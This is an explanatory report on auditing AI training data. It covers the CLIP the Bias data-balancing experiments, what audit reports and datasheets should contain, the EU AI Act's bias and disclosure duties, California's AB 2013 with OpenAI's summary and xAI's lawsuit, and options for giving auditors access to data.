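The largest experiment with images is by Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*. The team at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP models on original and balanced versions of WebLI, a collection of image-text pairs. They balanced the data by giving each pair a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which decides how likely it is to stay. If *s* is 1 for a pair that shows a woman and 0 otherwise, *π* is the target share of women, and *y* is 1 for a pair that mentions a given occupation, the weights have to satisfy

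|average of *q*(*s* − *π*)*y*| ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is a small tolerance. Take 100 pairs about pilots, 30 with women and 70 with men, and a target of 50%. The women contribute 30 × 0.5 = 15 to the sum and the men 70 × (−0.5) = −35. Keeping all the women and 30 of the men brings it to zero. A second condition does the same for the dataset as a whole. Over all the occupations, this cost only about 10% of the pairs.

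Balancing the training data easily changed the models' default gender. The researchers measured this by having the models label ordinary ImageNet pictures "man" or "woman", a task in which a fair model should favor neither label. Using balanced data for just the last 10% of training was enough to shift the result. Returning to the original data at the end undid the improvement just as quickly.

Associations between gender and occupations were harder to remove. They weakened in proportion to how long the model trained on balanced data, whether that training came first or last, so a developer who wants to reduce them should use balanced data from the start. In a longer training run with SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP, the team showed the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which was, for example, the nurse. The table shows the gap between the genders for the most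 skewed occupation.

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender 69.4% of the time. Because the team changed the data and kept the model design the same, the reduction is good evidence that skewed data cause part of the model's skew. But most of the gap remained. If the direct pairing of gender and occupation were the whole cause, balancing it should have brought the gap close to zero.

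Indirect associations may account for some of the rest. A model could still link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The team tried to break these links by also balancing gender against a list of related objects, such as computers and briefcases. This helped with the default gender but made the occupational associations worse, probably because no selection of pairs could satisfy so many conditions at once. The SigLIP run included these extra conditions, so balancing occupations alone might have closed more of the gap. Errors in the automatic gender and occupation labels would also leave some skew in the supposedly balanced data.

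Balanced models told men from women as well as before and became better at classifying objects. They became worse at matching pictures with captions because balancing had removed many pictures of people. In the SigLIP run, which used a stricter quality filter, both object classification and caption matching improved slightly.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced only perceived gender, and success with gender may not carry over to race. Hamidieh and colleagues tested a version of CLIP that other researchers had adjusted after training to reduce its bias, and found that correcting for gender can significantly increase racial bias. That correction changed the model rather than the data, but a developer who rebalances a dataset by gender would be wise to measure racial bias again.

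## Using audits in documentation and law

Auditors rarely control the data they examine, so an audit improves a dataset only if somebody else acts on it, and often nobody does. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked at audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, campaign groups and consultancies, and found that only some held anyone to account.

### What an audit report has to contain

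The makers of Tiny Images withdrew it over slurs, and LAION withdrew its datasets over images of child abuse. Hardly anyone defends such material, and the researchers who found the abuse images passed on the links, so it was clear what LAION had to delete. Findings about a dataset's composition or associations are harder to act on because no single item is at fault. Audits that report them need to give enough detail for readers to work out what a remedy would involve.

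A dataset's maker can do very little if an auditor reports only that 0.3% of its 400 million captions are hateful. A more useful report would state that the auditor drew 384,000 captions at random from a copy of a given date, that a named classifier scored 1,150 of them above 0.5, and that two people read 400 of the flagged captions and judged 240 to be hateful. The maker could then estimate that deleting every caption the classifier flags in the full dataset would remove about 1.2 million, of which 720,000 are hateful and 480,000 harmless. If the auditor also sorted the harmless captions by the group they mention, the maker could see which groups would lose the most harmless captions.

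Different readers need different information from an audit. The dataset's maker needs the row identifiers of the flagged items. Identifiers of private or sexual pictures should go only to the maker, because a public list would help people find the pictures. A developer with its own copy of the dataset needs the classifier and its settings, because broken links and extra filters mean that no two copies are exactly the same. A regulator needs to know which baseline the auditor chose and why.

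### Datasheets, data cards and metadata

Dataset makers can also publish this kind of information themselves. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets modelled on the specification sheets that come with electronic components. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief* lists the stages a datasheet covers: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. It adds that training data transparency has no accepted standard, only several similar proposals.

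A dataset's maker can fill in a datasheet honestly without answering an auditor's main questions. LAION truthfully answered that LAION-5B has no markers for age or gender, but that answer doesn't show who is in the pictures. A better question would be whether the maker has measured the dataset's composition, how, and with what error rate.

Data cards, which Google researchers proposed in 2022, arrange similar information in layers, so that a manager can read a summary and an engineer can read the details. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, puts the description into a file that software can read, with optional fields for known biases and for the annotators' backgrounds. If these fields have been filled in, software can search thousands of datasets for those that document, for example, speakers' accents.

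The evidence on how well dataset makers fill in such documents is mixed at best. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues scored the documentation of 25 datasets from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, against criteria from archives and libraries. They found that machine learning researchers struggle to apply standard data curation principles. Archivists decide what is worth keeping and record why, while many machine learning researchers collect as much as they can. But some of the poor results may come from the scoring, because the two fields sometimes use the same word for different things and the criteria left scorers a lot of room for interpretation.

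Dataset makers can't always get the information, either. Some of those whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed had hired annotators through companies that would not disclose who the annotators were or exactly what they earned. These makers cannot report, for example, whether the people who labelled pictures by ethnicity came from one country or many. Makers also had no reliable way to find out who was using their data, so they could not easily warn users of a fault. Documentation also often gets lost when developers combine datasets, according to MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024). Including a description in the data file would help, though a developer could still discard it.

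### Bias checks under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats high-risk systems and general-purpose models separately. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine the training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

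These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

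Article 10 partly settles the choice of baseline, because it refers to the people on whom the system will be used. An auditor of a tool that ranks job applicants in Portugal would compare its data with applicants in Portugal, not the world population. But the Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" representative data. It is also unclear how a company that builds such a tool on someone else's language model could check the pretraining data, which it has probably never seen.

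In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out what a developer would have to disclose to meet each of lawmakers' goals. To judge whether data represent a group of customers or society at large, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset, and they argue that existing policies often don't require developers to provide either. That is true of disclosure to the public, but Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities access to the datasets behind high-risk systems where they need it. Those authorities may not have the staff to use this access. Shen and colleagues also point out that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since developers can correct for a skew during training. A check of the data under Article 10 therefore can't replace a test of the finished system.

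### Using sensitive data to find bias

To measure bias by race, an auditor needs data on race, and EU data protection law forbids processing such data unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, created an exception for providers of high-risk systems. They may process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must control who sees the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

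Sensitive data in this sense include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender is not on the list, so counting men and women does not require the exception. The ban on access by others complicates independent audits that break data down by race, because the provider could share totals but not the labels behind them. The European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models as part of the 2026 amendment, so anyone relying on it should check the amended text first.

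### ETSI's data quality metrics

Companies that must show their data are good enough will want numbers. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a technical report in 2026 that defines 18 metrics with formulas. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes four groups of metrics, which cover basics such as completeness and duplicates; whether the data are available, documented and up to date; fairness; and privacy.

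The metrics' developers tested them on sensor readings from aircraft engines, which scored well, and on a US census dataset that records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. About 31% of the men in the census data earned more than that, as did about 11% of the women. ETSI's report treats a gap of nearly three to one as a warning sign of bias.

The metric is a warning sign, but it does not show what is wrong. If a third of the people in the dataset were women, they would make up about 15% of the high earners, 55% below their overall share. The metric would be the same whether the dataset accurately recorded unequal pay or the people who compiled it missed many well-paid women. If the record is accurate, the inequality matters to a bank that wants to train a lending model on the data, but collecting better data would not fix it.

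The metrics also assume that the dataset has columns for sex and income, which scraped datasets lack. In the census data, age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals, yet an auditor needs these same details to compare groups. A company that deleted them would improve its privacy score but could no longer calculate its fairness score.

### The EU's public summary of training data

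Article 53 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. According to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, the EU's AI Office released a template for the summary in July 2025, and the duty took effect on 2 August 2025.

The template covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the template for accepting broad ranges where the group had asked for exact figures on size and composition. If a range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the largest dataset in it can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The template does not require figures by gender or race. It is more useful for culture, because developers have to list the web domains from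 which they scraped the most data. An auditor could count how many of these are Kenyan or Indonesian.

ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that only four providers had published the required summary by March 2026, all of them with small or open-source models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027, which explains some of the gaps, but the large developers have released many models since then. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

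### California's twelve topics and OpenAI's answers

A similar California law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the developer of a generative AI system to post documentation about the training data before making the system, or a substantial modification of it, available to Californians (*Civil Code section 3111*). The law covers systems released since 2022, including free ones.

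The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. The table shows them alongside what OpenAI wrote in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

| Topic | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
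| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, data from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data may be under copyright, some are in the public domain |
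| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Partners give access to some data; no mention of purchases or licences |
| Personal information | May be included |
| Aggregate consumer information | May be included |
| Cleaning and processing, and their purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy, and steps to reduce personal information |
| Period of collection | Since about 2018, and continuing |
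| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Used |

OpenAI gives one set of answers for all its systems. It released GPT-3 in 2020, so the date it gives for first use presumably refers only to systems that the law covers. OpenAI says that the data "may include" personal information, which does not clearly answer the law's requirement to state whether they do.

The summary gives no information about gender, race or culture in the data. It does not describe who appears in the pictures, which words accompany them, or how much of the material is hateful or sexual, and it names no languages or countries. The line on processing names no filters, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI removed pages about gay people, as the C4 blocklist did. OpenAI refers readers to its system cards for more information about how it develops its systems.

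OpenAI did not have to answer these questions, since none of the twelve topics covers them. But fuller answers would still have helped. If a developer named the Common Crawl snapshots or open datasets it had used, readers could consult the published audits of those datasets. If it named its word lists and classifiers, an auditor could run them on open data and estimate whom they remove.

Other developers write in much the same way. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes statements by Google and the French developer Mistral that list public data, licensed data and user data in general terms. In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expects many companies to model their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so short summaries may well become the norm.

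Enforcement is unlikely to change this soon. Shen and colleagues note that AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and that the most likely route, California's Unfair Competition Law, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that discloses copyrighted material risks a far more expensive lawsuit, so a vague summary is the cheaper choice. The state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

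Nobody can easily check whether a developer's summary of its training data is true. Shen and colleagues compare the problem with food labels in the United States. In 1994 the national food regulator sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Inspectors can buy food and test it, but testing a trained model cannot show that a developer left a source out of its summary, because the model reproduces only some of what it was trained on.

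### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California over the law, objecting that even these summaries reveal too much. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argues that the sources and size of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets. It says a rival that learned of an unusual source could acquire the same data and catch up. xAI also argues that forcing it to publish such details takes its property without compensation, and that the law is too vague and violates its freedom of speech. It adds that consumers care how a model performs and would learn more from test results than from technical details about data.

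The last point has some force, though testing a model cannot replace an audit of its data. The argument about trade secrets is much stronger for some facts than for others. A competitor could benefit from learning the name of a little-known archive of legal briefs, but knowing what share of the people pictured look like women would hardly help it build a rival to Grok. The share of data in each language falls somewhere in between, because developers choose it partly to improve performance.

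On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech once the court has more evidence. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on 18 November. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

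xAI claimed that California's real aim was to expose data the state considers biased and so influence models' output. Bernal replied that the words xAI objected to came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law itself suggested such an aim. The law has therefore survived so far partly because it does not require developers to disclose what dataset audits measure, which matters for future laws.

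A law that required developers to report audit findings about their datasets might not survive a First Amendment challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, think that courts are more likely to uphold requirements to disclose facts, such as the sources of the data, than requirements to disclose judgements, such as an assessment of possible bias. In 2024 an appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on topics including hate speech and racism. By this reasoning, a state could probably require developers to publish the share of text in each language. Requiring a hate content rate would be riskier, because people disagree about what counts as hate. A count by perceived race would be hard to classify, since it looks like a fact but depends on contested categories.

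On appeal, California's lawyers still raise the issue of bias, arguing that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from, Popular AI reports. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, supports the state. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that large companies hold back information about systems that are becoming part of public life, and that transparency laws can reduce their control over it.

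### Contents and reasons

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that better lists of a dataset's contents would not be enough, because they reveal little about why the contents are there or how anyone could contest them. Developers make many small decisions as they go along, then write documentation that presents them as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers never learn that the developers could have decided otherwise. For example, companies collect web pages with their own software, and outsiders don't know how it prioritises pages to visit. Orr cites research suggesting that such priorities can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions.

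Orr also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers score developers on what they disclose. In December 2025 the index found that training data remained among the most opaque parts of AI development, particularly how developers acquire the data and what the data are like. The index measures disclosure, not data quality, so a developer could score well by reporting that its dataset is badly skewed.

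Orr is right that reasons matter. LAION's makers at least disclosed that they had chosen their first CLIP threshold by looking at examples, so others could ask which examples and in which languages. However, reasons can't replace counts. C4's makers had an understandable reason for their blocklist, but somebody had to examine the discarded documents to learn whom it affected.

### Privacy and access for auditors

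If developers published all their training data, auditors would have what they need, but the people in the data could be harmed. Scraped datasets contain private photographs, addresses and illegal images, and each new copy makes them available to more people. Removing names is not enough to protect the people in the data, as the census example shows.

There are several levels of access between a vague summary and full publication. The table's first column follows the levels set out by Shen and colleagues, and the second applies them to audits.

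| What the developer provides | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| A description of sources and processing | Which archives and filters the developer reports using |
| A search that answers yes or no | Whether a particular page or picture is in the data |
| A large random sample | Shares of common groups and languages, associations, hate content rates |
| The whole dataset | The same for rare groups, and matches with lists of illegal images |

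A yes-or-no search would let people find out whether their pictures were used. Shen and colleagues know of no current policy that requires one. Such a search also has risks, because a stranger could use it to check whether somebody had posted in a forum for people with HIV. The developer could ask for proof of identity, but that means collecting more personal data.

A public random sample would let people answer most questions about composition, but it would also reveal much of what xAI wants to keep secret. In a sample of 384,000 documents, a website that supplied one document in 10,000 would appear about 38 times, so competitors would recognise nearly every important source.

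Several groups want trusted outsiders to examine data that the public cannot see. Shen and colleagues recommend policies that strengthen intermediaries, such as researchers, journalists and non-profit groups, because ordinary consumers cannot make sense of technical disclosures. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* calls for legal minimum standards of transparency. Hugging Face, which hosts open datasets and models, would gain from such rules. The EU has a precedent in its Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms.

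In copyright cases, American courts have let people suing AI companies inspect training data under orders that forbid disclosure. xAI cites such orders as proof that information about datasets is valuable and secret. The orders are also evidence that outsiders can examine the data without making them public.

In an audit of this kind, the developer could fix the order of its documents before the auditor chooses row numbers at random, so that the developer cannot pick flattering examples. The auditor would run classifiers on the developer's computers, read a few hundred flagged items there, and take away only totals, leaving out any small enough to identify someone. To check that the developer trained on these data, the auditor could test whether the model predicts them better than similar text it was not trained on. This test can confirm that the data were used, but it cannot prove that the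 developer has shown all of its training data.

The rules would also have to settle who picks the auditor, who pays the auditor and who decides what the auditor may publish. If the developer does all three, unwelcome results may never be published. The developer would have to keep a sample of the unfiltered data so that the auditor can check the filters too.
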